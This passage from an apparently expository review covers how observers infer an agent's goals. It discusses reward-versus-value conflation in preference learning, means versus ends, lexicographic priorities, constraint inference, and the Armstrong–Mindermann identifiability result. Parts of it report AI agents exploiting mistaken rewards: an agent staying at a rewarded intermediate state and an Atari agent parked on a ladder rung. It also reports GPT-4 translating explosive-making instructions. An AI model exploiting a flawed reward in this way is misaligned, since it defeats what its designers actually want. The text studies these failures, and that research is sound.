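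Suppose an observer gets every reward right except the one at the means, and sets that one at 1 instead of −1. Although this is only a twentieth of the reward at the end, an agent trained on the observer's version can collect 1 at every step by staying at the means, whereas the full circuit averages (1 + 20) / 102 = 0.21 per step. So the agent stays at the means forever, which is the worst possible result by the true reward. The circuit averages so little because the wait in the common state is long. If the wait averaged less than 19 steps, the agent would still do better to go round.

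Marklund and colleagues define this kind of error precisely. An inferred reward r̂ *conflates* the true reward r with the value V if, for some positive number c and some constant k,

c r̂ + k = (1 − β) r + βV,

where β is greater than 0 and at most 1. The number β is the degree of conflation. At β = 1, the observer has mistaken value for reward completely. The numbers c and k allow for harmless changes of unit and constant.

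Without discounting, a state's value is how much more reward the agent can expect from there onward than if it received the best average reward at every step. Setting the common state's value to 0 gives the means a value of 18.63 and the end a value of 19.81. The means has a negative reward but nearly as much value as the end, because the agent has already got through the long wait. With 10% conflation, the inferred reward at the means is 0.9 × (−1) + 0.1 × 18.63 = 0.96, close to the 1 in the example above.

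The table shows the average reward per step for three policies, by the true reward and by two mistaken ones.

| Policy | True reward | Reward of 1 at the means | Value treated as reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always try to move on | 0.19 | 0.21 | 0.38 |
| Stay in the common state | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Go to the means and stay | −1 | 1 | 18.63 |

With these numbers, conflation above about 6% keeps the agent at the means. If M were very large, about 1% would be enough. The paper's first theorem shows that for any minimum degree of conflation, however small, there are environments of this form, with M large enough and ε small enough, in which an agent that maximises the inferred reward gets −1 per step.

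Rewarding useful steps can be harmful if the reward treats means as ends, because an agent that stays at the means then collects the reward again at every step. Potential shaping rewards useful steps safely because an agent gains nothing from it by staying at the means. Marklund and colleagues expect treating means as ends to cause problems wherever the end is hard to revisit and some unrewarding but promising state is easy to revisit.

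### How learning from choices goes wrong

An observer might make this mistake through carelessness, but a common method of learning from people's choices also produces it. In this method, a person watches two short clips of behaviour and says which is better. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022), by W. Bradley Knox and colleagues, notes that recent work had assumed people compare clips by their *partial return*, the total reward within each clip. A Boltzmann rule then turns the difference between the totals into a probability of choosing each clip.

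People choosing between clips of behaviour often care about what would happen after a clip ends. In *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, Marklund and Van Roy (2024) give the example of someone comparing clips of chess games. She may prefer a clip in which the opponent loses a queen, even though she cares only about winning, because she expects the player to go on to win. They also cite 2017 experiments by Paul Christiano and colleagues, in which the learned rewards reflected rewards that people anticipated.

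Marklund and Van Roy therefore suggest that people compare clips by their *bootstrapped return*, which is the reward within the clip plus the value of its final state. For example, the standard method could learn from such a person's comparison of two one-step clips that begin in the same state, one ending in state x and the other in state y.

1. The person has the same reward from the starting state in both clips, so it cancels. Her choice depends on V(x) − V(y).
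2. The standard method assumes that her choice depends only on rewards. The starting state's reward cancels here too, which leaves r̂(x) − r̂(y).
3. With unlimited data, the method matches her choice probabilities exactly, so r̂(x) − r̂(y) = V(x) − V(y).

If a chain of such comparisons links all the states, the inferred reward equals the value everywhere, apart from a constant. Marklund and colleagues prove this in their second theorem and apply it to the three-state environment in their third. With ε = 0.01, an agent trained on the inferred reward gets the worst possible result whenever M is above about 1.01. Reaching the end is worthwhile only if M is above 1, so the method fails in almost every case where there is something to gain.

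These theorems assume unlimited data. With M = 20, the person would choose a clip ending in the common state over one ending at the means only about once in 120 million comparisons, so nobody could measure the difference of 18.63 accurately. The problem remains despite this inaccuracy, because even a small positive reward at the means can be enough to keep the agent there. Longer clips would help somewhat, since more of each score would come from rewards within the clip, but the method would then recover a mixture of reward and value.

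A better behaviour model can avoid the problem. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* proposes that people judge clips by *regret*, which measures how far each action falls short of the best available. In the three-state environment, staying at the means falls short by 1.19 and moving on by 0, so a person who judges this way would reject the clip of an agent staying there. A follow-up by the same group, *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023), examines what happens if an engineer treats these scores as rewards. Marklund and colleagues recount that the best policy stays the same if the scores are exact, but that agents trained on approximate scores did badly in several environments.

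The regret model also depends on the person being right about the world. Marklund and Van Roy describe a robot that has to reach treasure on a grid quickly. In one clip it takes a single step to the left edge, and in the other it takes two steps. A person who believes that the grid wraps round, so that leaving on the left brings the robot back on the right, may prefer the first clip. If the grid doesn't wrap round, a learner that knows this and assumes the person knows it too will conclude that she wants the robot at the left edge for its own sake.

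Marklund and Van Roy's own method estimates two functions from the choices, one for reward and one for the value the person expects. Her mistake about the grid then affects the value estimate, and the reward estimate can still be correct. Clips that end in the same place make this separation possible. Suppose one clip shows the agent staying at the means for a step, and the other shows it arriving there from the common state. The person expects the same things to happen after either clip, so those expectations cancel, and her choice reveals the reward of −1 for being at the means.

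Marklund and colleagues prove that the method recovers a reward that ranks possible futures as the person does, under two conditions. A reward function must be able to represent her preferences over complete futures, and she must judge every clip by imagining how it continues in one consistent way. The second condition is demanding, since she may well be more optimistic after a clip that went smoothly. They doubt that perfect separation is achievable, and their first theorem shows why a small remaining error may matter.

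They also found a likely case of conflation in a 2018 paper by Borja Ibarz and colleagues, who trained agents to play Atari games using learned rewards. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the agent has to cross a ladder to reach a key and finish the level. The trained agent climbed to the top rung and stayed there. As in the three-state environment, it could revisit the top rung any number of times, but finishing the level ended the game. The match is only approximate, because a learned reward is unlikely to be an exact mixture of reward and value, and the first theorem covers only the three-state environment.

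### Cutting the link between means and end

An observer who can change the environment can run a more direct test by cutting the link between a means and its end and seeing whether the agent still pursues the means. Ward and colleagues make this exact with a diagram whose arrows run from the agent's decision to the outcomes it affects, and from those outcomes to whatever the agent cares about. They prove that an agent can intend an outcome only if a path of arrows runs from the decision through the outcome to something the agent cares about. The same condition applies to what Tom Everitt and colleagues call an *instrumental control incentive*, which an agent has when controlling an outcome separately from its decision's other effects would matter to it.

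Their test for intention, which checks whether an agent changes course when an outcome is guaranteed, can't by itself separate means from ends. In one demonstration, they told the language model GPT-4 to get a user to say "banana", and that the user would do so only after saying "monkey". GPT-4 stopped hinting at "monkey" once the user had said it, and started hinting at "banana". It would also have stopped hinting at "banana" once the user had said it, so both words pass the test.

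Cutting an arrow does separate them. If the key matters only because of the door, every path from the key to the agent's reward runs through the door. Once the door is gone, an optimal agent that understands the change has no reason to fetch the key. If it still goes for the key, there must be some other path from the key to reward, and the agent may want the key for its own sake.

But the agent may want the key for its own sake and still leave it behind. Suppose someone props open the door in the corridor, so the agent can walk through at once for a reward of 10. If fetching the key first delays that reward by one step and the discount factor is 0.9, then fetching it is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9 plus the value of the key itself. The agent will fetch the key if it values it at 2, but not if it values it at 0.5. To detect a weak liking for the key, the observer has to let the agent pick it up without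 delaying the reward.

The observer also has to break the link between the action and the outcome without changing anything else. Ward and colleagues asked GPT-4 to translate French instructions for making the explosive C-4, and it did. When the user added that he already knew how to make C-4, it refused. Taken at face value, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach him, since it stopped helping once he would know anyway. A more plausible explanation is that the extra sentence made GPT-4 notice what the text was about or give more weight to avoiding harm.

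### A key with no door

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, tried removing the door. Their agent was GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small language model from OpenAI, which received a text map of a maze at each step and chose a direction. The prompt told it to reach a goal square in as few steps as possible. They ran about 100 trials of each version:

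- **The key is necessary.** A locked door blocks the way. The agent fetched the key and reached the goal every time, and 98.7% of its moves were optimal.
- **The key is useless.** With the door removed, the agent still picked up the key in 17% of trials. Of its moves that were not optimal, 75% were towards the key.
- **The key is useless but free.** Two equally short paths lead to the goal, and a useless key lies on one of them. The agent picked it up in 67.3% of trials.

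The drop from 100% to 17% is good evidence that the key was mainly a means. In a broader test of ten models, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026, *Instrumental Choices*) also found that agents used a permitted shortcut 7.6 percentage points less often when it no longer helped with the task. They caution, however, that behaviour does not reveal a model's underlying goals.

The 17% needs another explanation, and the 67.3% may too. An agent with no preference between the two paths would find the key about half the time, and would be unlikely to reach 67.3% by chance. But agents can favour one path for reasons unrelated to keys, such as a tendency to go right first. Arghal and colleagues ran the same maze without the key, which could have settled this, but they don't report how often the agent took each path there. They do report that it reached the goal slightly less often with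 the key (71.4% of the time) than without it (75.5%), but with about 100 trials of each, that difference could easily be chance.

Even if the key did attract the agent, fetching it need not have been an end in itself. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games, and did not always suppress that association in favour of the goal in the prompt. Fetching the key would then be something like a habit that persists after it has stopped serving its purpose.

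The agent may also have misread the task. The prompt's explanation of how doors work included the sentence "You must pick up the key before you can open the door." A careless reader could take this to mean the key is always necessary, and the researchers had set the model to low reasoning effort. In that case the key was still a means, but to an end that existed only in the agent's mistaken picture of the maze.

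The agent may also have been cautious. If it thought there was even a 1% chance of needing the key, picking up one on its path would be sensible, while going out of its way for one might not be. Caution fits a higher rate of key collection in the two-path maze than in the maze with the door removed, but a weak liking for keys fits it equally well.

Further experiments could narrow this down. Telling the agent plainly in the prompt that the maze has no doors and that keys do nothing should stop it from collecting them if it had misread the task or was being cautious. Giving the key an invented name, while describing its function in the same words, should weaken any association with games. If the agent still collected the object after both changes, and accepted longer detours to get it, that would be much stronger evidence that it wanted the object as an end in itself.

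A means can also become an end. Marklund and colleagues mention that biologists explain the desires for food and play this way. Both helped our ancestors to reproduce, but people want them whether or not they affect reproduction. So if an agent still pursues something after losing its original reason, an observer should not assume that the agent is confused.

Cutting the link between a means and an end also tests only that link. Suppose Alice's assistant finds an ice cream that is as healthy as vegetables, and she believes that it is. If she switches, she had been eating vegetables for her health. If she doesn't, she may like the taste of vegetables, but she may also eat them because they are cheaper or because she wants to set an example for her children. The assistant would have to rule out each of these other reasons before concluding that she eats vegetables for their own sake, and it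 can only test the reasons it has thought of. A switch wouldn't show that health is her final goal either, since she may want to be healthy so she can keep working.

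## Inferring which goal takes priority

An observer can learn which of two goals takes priority only when the goals conflict, such as on a day when the woman who waters her plants and makes soup has time for just one.

A courier must choose between two routes, each rated for safety and speed in whole numbers from 0 to 3. These ratings allow 16 kinds of route and 120 possible pairs. In 84 of these pairs, one route is at least as good as the other on both ratings, so any courier who wants safety and speed will take it. In the other 36, one route is safer and the other is faster, and only these choices can show which goal has priority.

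How the observer collects the choices also matters. A courier who picks one route from five shows that she prefers it to the other four, but not how she would rank those four. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) proves that comparisons between arbitrary pairs of options can rule out rewards that demonstrations of the best behaviour leave open.

### Safety first, trade-offs and constraints

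Three couriers might resolve the conflicts in different ways:

- **Safety first.** She takes the safer route and considers speed only if the routes are equally safe. This is a lexicographic ordering.
- **Weighted trade-off.** She scores each route as 4s + v and takes the one with the higher score.
- **Constraint.** She rejects any route with a safety rating below 2 and takes the fastest of the rest.

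The first two couriers make the same choice in all 120 pairs. One step of safety is worth 4 points to the weighted courier, and the speed ratings differ by at most 3, so extra speed can never make up for a lower safety rating. Any safety weight above 3 produces the same choices. Even a courier who scored routes as 2s + v would choose differently in only 3 pairs, though she would be indifferent in another 6.

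If the courier knows exactly what each route is like, an observer can tell the first two apart only by offering a wider range of routes. Given a choice between s = 0, v = 10 and s = 1, v = 0, the weighted courier takes the fast route, which scores 10 against 4, while the safety-first courier takes the safer one. But a courier with a weight of 11 on safety would also take the safer route. A single choice of speed over safety would refute a strict safety-first ordering, provided it wasn't a mistake, but no finite number of safe choices can establish one, because a large enough weight on safety would explain them all.

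The two kinds of priority differ mathematically when the ratings can take any value in a range. For a single score to reproduce safety first, the routes at each level of safety would need their own interval of numbers, with no overlap between intervals. Each interval would then contain a different fraction, but there are more levels of safety than fractions, so the intervals can't all fit. However, an observer sees only finitely many choices, and some weight on safety can always reproduce those.

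Gambles can distinguish the two couriers using only the original ratings. Suppose one route is certain to have s = 3 and v = 0, which is worth 12 to the weighted courier. Another has s = 3 and v = 3, worth 15, but with probability p it has s = 0 and v = 0 instead. The weighted courier takes the gamble whenever p is below 20%, while a courier who puts expected safety first refuses it for any p above zero.

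*Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) turns this refusal into an axiom. Under its Safety First axiom, any chance of the unsafe outcome, however small, makes a gamble worse than every safe alternative. This preference violates *continuity*, one of the four axioms from which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that a rational agent maximises the expected value of a single number. Hausner showed in 1954 that an agent that satisfies the other three axioms maximises a list of numbers instead, in lexicographic order.

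In practice, gambles have the same limitation as wider options. A courier with weight w accepts the gamble only when p is below 1/(w + 1), so one with a weight of 1,000 would refuse even a 1-in-1,000 risk. The observer would have to offer gambles with ever smaller risks of an accident to rule out a very large weight. Shakerinava and colleagues acknowledge that goals an agent will never trade off may be uncommon. Anyone who drives to a shop for ice cream accepts a small risk of death for something much less important.

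The courier with the constraint stops caring about safety once a route is safe enough. The table shows what each courier would choose, with routes written as (s, v). The third courier is assumed to reject any route that might have a safety rating below 2.

| Options | Safety first | 4s + v | At least 2 for safety, then speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) or (1, 3) | (2, 1) | (2, 1) | (2, 1) |
| (3, 0) or (2, 3) | (3, 0) | (3, 0) | (2, 3) |
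| (1, 0) or (0, 10) | (1, 0) | (0, 10) | Neither |
| (3, 0), or a gamble: 90% (3, 3), 10% (0, 0) | (3, 0) | Gamble | (3, 0) |

If her minimum were 3, the top of the scale, she would behave exactly like the safety-first courier whenever a route with that rating was available. They would differ only when there was no such route, because she would then stay at home. We can also rewrite her constraint as a lexicographic ordering with a cap on the first goal: she first maximises the smaller of s and 2, and then v. This version differs from the strict constraint only when every route is too dangerous.

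Constraints and weighted trade-offs can also produce the same behaviour. In an example from Shakerinava and colleagues, the shortest path to a target crosses a danger zone. An agent that pays a penalty for time in the zone may cut across a corner of it, and so may an agent with a fixed limit on that time. To tell the two apart, an observer could make the short cut more valuable. The first agent might then spend longer in the zone, but the second would stay within its limit.

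A limit on average risk can make an agent look undecided. Suppose a courier accepts an average accident risk of up to 5%, and chooses between a slow route with no risk and a fast one with a 10% risk. Her best policy is to take the fast route half the time. An observer who assumed she was Boltzmann-rational would conclude that she valued the two routes equally. If the risk on the fast route rose to 20%, she would take it exactly a quarter of the time, which would be an unlikely coincidence if she were merely indifferent.

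### Learning an ordering from comparisons

Real agents make inconsistent choices and ignore small differences. Hüyük, Zame and van der Schaar (2022), in *Inferring Lexicographically-Ordered Rewards from Preferences*, allow for both in a method called LORI. Its data are the number of times the agent chose each option over each other option. For goal i, with reward rᵢ, the probability that x is significantly better than y is

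P(x beats y on goal i) = 1 / (1 + exp(−αᵢ(rᵢ(x) − rᵢ(y) − εᵢ))).

The number εᵢ is a threshold of indifference. If x is ahead by exactly εᵢ, it beats y half the time. The number αᵢ controls how consistent the agent is. Swapping x and y gives the probability that y beats x, and the remaining probability is the chance that the agent sees no significant difference. Only then does it consider the next goal, so with two goals

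P(x chosen over y) = P(x beats y on goal 1) + P(no difference on goal 1) × P(x beats y on goal 2).

A computer then adjusts the rewards and thresholds to maximise the likelihood, which is the product of these probabilities over all the observed choices. The observer doesn't have to say which goal comes first, because the search includes both orders.

Hüyük and colleagues tested LORI on simulated chemotherapy, which shrinks a tumour but also lowers the patient's white blood cell count. The simulated experts wanted an average count of at least 5 and, subject to that, the smallest possible tumour. This is a constraint in lexicographic form, where the first reward is the average count capped at 5.

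After learning from 1,000 comparisons between treatment histories, LORI predicted 92.4% of new comparisons correctly. T-REX, which fits a single reward to the same comparisons, predicted 89.1% correctly. Bayesian IRL predicted 88.1%, but it learned only from the treatments, which the simulated clinicians had chosen at random about half the time.

LORI's lead over T-REX is modest, and LORI's accuracy varied by about 2.7 points over five runs. Its rewards also included a cap like the one in the true goal, whereas the other two methods used plain weighted sums, so some of the advantage may come from the cap rather than the ordering. When Hüyük and colleagues repeated the test with experts who had a single weighted reward, LORI scored 96.9% and T-REX 97.0%. Because LORI can also reproduce a weighted trade-off, a good fit is evidence of ordered goals only if a single reward fits worse.

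Goals lower in an ordering are harder to detect because they matter only when the options tie on every higher goal. In another simulation, the agent had ten ordered goals and the observer saw 10,000 comparisons, but predictions stopped improving after the seventh goal.

### A 65-day limit in liver allocation

Hüyük and colleagues also applied LORI to liver transplants in the United States in 2019. They counted each transplant as a preference for the recipient over the other patients waiting, which gave about 2.45 million comparisons. They described patients by *need*, which reflects how soon a patient would probably die without a transplant, and *benefit*, the extra time the organ would probably give them, both in days.

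T-REX's reward weighted need at 0.0137 per day and benefit at 0.0086, so 1.6 days of benefit could always make up for a day of need. LORI's first reward was almost entirely need, with a weight of 0.0139 per day and a threshold of 0.8944. Dividing the threshold by the weight gives about 64 days. Hüyük and colleagues conclude that no difference in benefit can outweigh a difference in need of more than 65 days.

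This claim is slightly too strong, even if the model is right. "Outweigh" here means making the other patient the more likely recipient. If one patient's need is greater by 100 days and another would benefit far more, the fitted model gives the needier patient only about a 60% chance of receiving the organ. Benefit also has a weight of 0.0001 in the first reward, so on the published figures, an extra benefit of roughly 800 days could make up for a 70-day difference in need.

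The 65-day limit also depends on the form of the model. The records show who received each organ, but the estimates of need and benefit came from statistical models. The researchers assumed two ordered rewards, each a weighted sum. A single weighted sum cannot produce such a limit, so T-REX could not have found one. Among models with two ordered rewards, the data favoured putting need first. But a single reward in which need counts for progressively more as patients get sicker might lead to much the same allocations, with no point beyond which benefit stops mattering.

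The ordering matches what is known about the procedure. The US system offers organs according to a score for how sick patients are, and clinicians can then decline an offer in the hope of getting an organ that would benefit their patient more. The ordering therefore describes a system involving many people, and may not be the priority ordering of any one of them.

### What every ordering has in common

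Instead of finding the ordering that fits best, an observer can ask what is true of every ordering that fits. Wilson and George (2024), in *Efficient Inference and Computation of Optimal Alternatives for Preference Languages*, give an example about flights, which differ in airline (KLM or LAN), time (day or night) and class (economy or business). Suppose a traveller makes two statements:

1. She prefers KLM by day in economy to KLM at night in business.
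2. She considers KLM at night in business at least as good as LAN by day in economy.

If her priorities are lexicographic, the airline must come first, and she must prefer KLM. The second priority could be flying by day or flying economy. Under either ordering, she would rather fly LAN by day in economy than LAN at night in business, so the observer can predict that choice without knowing which priority comes second.

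But the conclusion about the airline depends on assuming that her priorities are lexicographic. Suppose she instead gives 2 points to flying by day, 1.5 to KLM and 1 to business class. Both statements are still true of her, since the three flights they mention score 3.5, 2.5 and 2. Yet she would choose LAN by day in business, which scores 3, over KLM at night in economy, which scores 1.5. An observer who assumed a lexicographic ordering would be certain, wrongly, that she would choose the KLM flight.

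### Cyclic choices

Some patterns of choice are evidence against a single reward. Any reward that ranks x above y and y above z must also rank x above z. Hüyük and colleagues point out that ordered goals with thresholds can break this rule. In their example, options x, y and z score (−0.6, 2), (0, 0) and (0.6, −2) on the first and second goals. Suppose the agent ignores any difference smaller than 1.

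- Between x and y, the difference on the first goal is only 0.6, so the agent uses the second goal and chooses x.
- Between y and z, the differences are the same, so it chooses y.
- Between x and z, the difference on the first goal is 1.2, which is large enough to matter, so it chooses z.

The paper's version has noise, with every α and ε set to 1, which makes the cycle much weaker. On the first goal, x beats y with probability 0.168, y beats x with probability 0.401, and the agent sees no difference with probability 0.431. In that last case, x wins on the second goal with probability 0.731. x therefore wins overall with probability 0.168 + 0.431 × 0.731 = 0.483.

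Hüyük and colleagues state that all three probabilities in the cycle are above one half, but two are below it: x beats y with a probability of about 0.48, and y beats z with the same probability. The probability that y beats x is only 0.422, and in the remaining 9.5% of cases neither goal decides between them. If the agent splits these ties evenly, as the simulated experts in the chemotherapy study did, the first two probabilities rise to 0.531 and the cycle holds. The third, for z over x, is 0.552 even without the ties.

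An observer would need about a thousand choices between x and y to distinguish 0.531 from 0.5, so a cycle this weak would be easy to miss. The absence of cycles is also only weak evidence against a lexicographic ordering, because a strict ordering with no thresholds never produces them.

### Choosing by one criterion and then another

*Sequentially Rationalizable Choice* (Manzini and Mariotti, 2007) studies a similar process in economics, without the noise. In its *rational shortlist method*, an agent uses one criterion to eliminate options and a second to choose among the rest. In one example, an arbitrator has to choose between allocations A, B and C. Somebody is better off under C than under A, and nobody is worse off, so the arbitrator eliminates A whenever C is available. Otherwise the arbitrator chooses the fairer allocation, and considers A fairer than B and B fairer than C.

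Offered two options at a time, the arbitrator chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A. When all three are available, C rules out A, and the arbitrator then chooses B over C because B is fairer. No single ranking could produce these choices, even though the procedure is sensible.

Manzini and Mariotti prove that an agent's choices fit some pair of criteria if and only if they satisfy two conditions:

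1. If the agent chooses an option from each of two menus, it also chooses that option from the two menus together.
2. If it chooses steak when the only alternative is fish, and also chooses steak from a long menu that includes fish, it never chooses fish from a shorter version of that menu that still includes steak.

These conditions rule out some behaviour. For example, a commuter might choose route B over each other route when only those two are open, but take route A when all the routes are open. No number of successive criteria can explain this, because nothing could eliminate B. The theory is testable only because the criteria stay the same from menu to menu. If each menu could have its own ranking, any choices would fit. Kalai, Rubinstein and Spiegler allow this, but they look for the smallest number of rankings that explains an agent's choices, and consider the explanation less meaningful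 the more rankings it needs.

Passing the test does not tell an observer what the two criteria are. Dutta and Horan (2013), in *Inferring Rationales from Choice*, work out how much of each criterion an observer can recover from the agent's choices alone. They use two rules, which we can apply to the arbitrator:

- A beats B in a pair, but the arbitrator chooses B when all three are available. The preference for A over B must belong to the second criterion, because otherwise A would have eliminated B.
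- Adding C to a menu of A and B changes the choice from A to B. The preference for C over A must belong to the first criterion, because C has to eliminate A before losing to B.

The arbitrator's preference for B over C could come from either criterion. The observer also can't tell whether the arbitrator thinks A is fairer than C, because whenever C is available, the arbitrator rules out A before considering fairness.

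The more consistent an agent's choices are, the less they reveal about its priorities. Dutta and Horan show that if the choices follow a single ranking, every way of dividing the agent's preferences between the two criteria fits those choices. A ranking of four options contains six pairwise preferences, so there are 2⁶ = 64 ways to divide them, including putting them all in one criterion. An observer who sees only the choices can learn which criterion comes first only if no single ranking explains all the choices. Independent information about the options, such as safety and speed ratings, can narrow the possibilities further.

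These inferences also assume that the agent makes no mistakes and that the observer knows its choice from every menu. With ten options, there are 1,013 menus of two or more. Dutta and Horan provide a test for observers who have seen choices from only some menus, but these observers can generally place fewer preferences with certainty.

### Inferring constraints from what agents avoid

An observer infers a constraint to explain why an agent never does something. Suppose a courier has three equally good routes and makes ten trips, all on the first two. If the third route is forbidden, the probability of each trip is one half instead of one third, so by the same reasoning as the size principle, the ten trips are 1.5¹⁰, or about 58, times as likely. But if the third route were so slow that she would take it only 1% of the time even if allowed, forbidding it would make her trips only about 1.1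 times as likely. Avoiding an option is evidence of a constraint only if the agent would otherwise have had a reason to choose it.

*Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (Shah, Lisowska and colleagues, 2026) applies this reasoning to several agents with different tastes but the same constraints. In its grid world, one simulated walker likes grass, another likes rocks, and neither may enter water. The method sorts 20 unlabelled paths into two groups, fits a maximum entropy reward to each group, and searches for unvisited squares that, if forbidden, would make the observed paths more likely. Different tastes can help identify the constraints, because a square that one walker merely dislikes may attract the other.

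The method found the water. It also marked some ordinary squares as forbidden because neither walker had visited them. Over 50 runs, it found about 96% of the forbidden squares on average, and about 13% of the squares it marked were open. Its average error was 0.027, compared with 0.25 and 0.36 for two earlier methods that assume everyone has the same goal. But a version of the new method with only one set of tastes did almost as well, so most of the improvement must have come from something other than allowing for different tastes.

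The results also depend on how much a constraint must improve the explanation before the method adds it. Shah and colleagues tried thresholds from 0.01 to 2 for the average gain in log-likelihood per path. In the courier's case, the gain is log 1.5 ≈ 0.41, so the third route would count as forbidden with a threshold of 0.05 but not with one of 0.5. A thousand trips that all avoided the third route would give the same average as ten, though they would be far stronger evidence.

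Shah and colleagues warn that, with a low threshold, the method can classify a dislike as a prohibition. The distinction is unclear even in their own results, where the fitted rewards for both walkers give water a negative weight, so either a dislike or a prohibition could explain why nobody enters it. The method also handles only absolute constraints, and would have trouble with a speed limit that drivers occasionally break.

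Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026), in *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, mainly consider cases in which the observer already knows the agent's reward. Their method uses examples of expert behaviour to learn how actions affect the agent's surroundings and to generate alternatives, close to what the expert did, that would have earned a higher reward. If the expert passed up such an alternative, a constraint probably ruled it out. The observer can therefore learn about a constraint without seeing anyone break it.

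The method relies on a standard result in optimisation, in which each constraint has a multiplier that measures how strongly it restricts the agent. If the agent is well within the constraint, the multiplier is zero. For example, a speed limit of 120 km/h has no effect on a driver who prefers 90, so her driving provides no evidence of the limit.

The observer needs to know the reward. A driver who always does exactly 50 km/h may be obeying a limit, or she may like driving at that speed. An observer could learn more by watching her when she is late for a flight. If she speeds up, she was trading speed off against something else. If she still does 50, she may be obeying a strict limit, or she may be making a trade-off in which catching the flight isn't worth the extra speed.

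## When the agent's beliefs and rationality are also unknown

So far, the observer has either known how the agent turns its goals into actions or assumed a correct model of it. Real observers rarely know this. People forget things, misjudge risks and give in to temptation, and many of their errors are systematic rather than random. To allow for these errors, an observer has to infer from the same behaviour both what the agent wants and how well it pursues it.

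*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that behaviour alone cannot separate an agent's reward from its *planner*, a model of behaviour that takes a reward and returns a policy. For any policy, there is a planner that returns it whatever the reward, so any reward can be paired with a planner that produces that policy.

### Four explanations of one policy

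Suppose Dana puts part of her pay into savings every payday. When she passes a shoe shop she buys a pair, and the next morning she takes them back for a refund. Most people would guess that she wants to save and gives in to temptation in shops. Armstrong and Mindermann construct three other explanations, which they call degenerate and which exist for any policy:

- **An indifferent planner with zero reward.** Dana wants nothing. Her planner produces these three actions whatever her reward is.
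- **A greedy planner with a reward for whatever she does.** Dana gets a reward of 1 for each thing she does and 0 for each thing she doesn't. Her planner picks the action with the highest immediate reward.
- **An anti-greedy planner with the opposite reward.** Dana gets −1 for each thing she does and 0 for each thing she doesn't. Her planner picks the action with the lowest immediate reward.

The table shows how much more reward each explanation assigns to what Dana does than to the alternative.

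| Situation | Dana's choice | Alternative | Tempted saver | Indifferent | Greedy | Anti-greedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payday | Save | Spend | +1 | 0 | +1 | −1 |
| Shoe shop | Buy | Walk past | −1 | 0 | +1 | −1 |
| Next morning | Return | Keep | +1 | 0 | +1 | −1 |

All four explanations fit her behaviour perfectly, but they differ on which of her choices are mistakes. The tempted saver makes one, the greedy Dana makes none, and the anti-greedy Dana gets everything wrong. A helpful assistant would steer the tempted saver past the shop, leave the greedy Dana alone and stop the anti-greedy Dana from saving.

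If each of the three differences can be −1, 0 or +1, there are 27 possible rewards. Three choices between two actions allow eight policies. A planner assigns one of these policies to each reward, so for any given reward, exactly one planner in eight produces Dana's policy. If the observer treats all planners as equally likely, her behaviour has a likelihood of 1/8 under every reward, and Bayes' rule leaves the observer's prior over rewards unchanged.

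An assistant in this position can't even guarantee a small loss. Tom Everitt and colleagues proved in 2017 that if an assistant knows nothing about the true reward, then whatever it does, there is some reward under which it loses at least half the maximum possible amount. Suppose the assistant makes the payday decision for Dana, and one option is worth 1 to her and the other −1, but the assistant doesn't know which. Choosing the wrong one leaves her 2 worse off than choosing the right one. Tossing a coin leaves her 1 worse off on average, and no other method guarantees a smaller expected loss.

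### Simplicity and more environments

When many explanations fit the evidence, scientists often prefer simple ones. The most general measure of simplicity is *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest program that outputs a description of something. Armstrong and Mindermann show that the degenerate explanations are also simple by this measure.

1. Take the shortest program for any planner and reward that fit Dana's behaviour.
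2. Add a short instruction that applies the planner to the reward. The result is her policy.
3. Add another short instruction that builds an indifferent planner from the policy and pairs it with a reward of zero.

If the original program takes a million bits and the extra instructions take 200, the indifferent explanation takes at most 1,000,200 bits. The same reasoning applies to the greedy and anti-greedy explanations. A short instruction can also reverse the signs of both the planner and the reward, even in a sensible explanation. For example, an explanation in which a woman wants to save money and usually succeeds becomes one in which she wants to be broke and usually fails.

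Other measures of simplicity have similar problems. Preferring a simple reward favours the indifferent explanation, whose reward is zero everywhere, and preferring a simple planner favours the greedy one. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex would exclude all three explanations, but an observer could still treat Dana as indifferent in some situations and greedy in others. Counting the program's running time doesn't exclude the indifferent explanation, because its planner needs no more time than the policy.

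New environments can separate rewards that produced the same behaviour when the observer knows the planner, but they may not help when the planner is also unknown. Suppose the shop stops giving refunds and Dana stops buying shoes. An observer who knew that she planned sensibly would conclude that she had been counting on the refund. But the new sign may instead have reminded her that she was trying to save. Her behaviour also fits an indifferent planner that includes the rule "walk past when there are no refunds". Adding this rule need not make that explanation much more complicated than its rivals, because the planner can contain whatever program best predicts Dana, paired with a reward of zero.

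### Normative assumptions

People nonetheless routinely judge each other's goals and lapses, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people share assumptions about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. They call these assumptions *normative* because nobody can derive them from observations alone, and compare the problem to David Hume's argument that we cannot deduce what ought to be from what is.

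For Dana, a normative assumption might be that if someone reverses a choice the next day, the original choice was a mistake and the reversal was not. Of the four explanations in the table, only the tempted saver fits this assumption. But the assumption would still allow other strange explanations, such as one in which Dana wants to avoid owning shoes and doesn't care about money, so the observer would need further assumptions. It may also be false, because Dana may have planned all along to wear the shoes to a party and return them.

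The choice of assumptions matters in practice. If an advert persuades Dana to buy something, she may now want the product, or the advert may have led her to act against what she wants. Her purchase is consistent with both explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann warn that a system that shows people manipulative adverts could treat the resulting sales as proof that people like the products.

People do not all share the same assumptions either. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1984 study in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. In a 1974 experiment, people disagreed about the rational answer to a problem involving gambles, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. An observer who adopts one person's view of what is rational therefore needs a reason for choosing that person's.

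### Could simplicity be enough after all?

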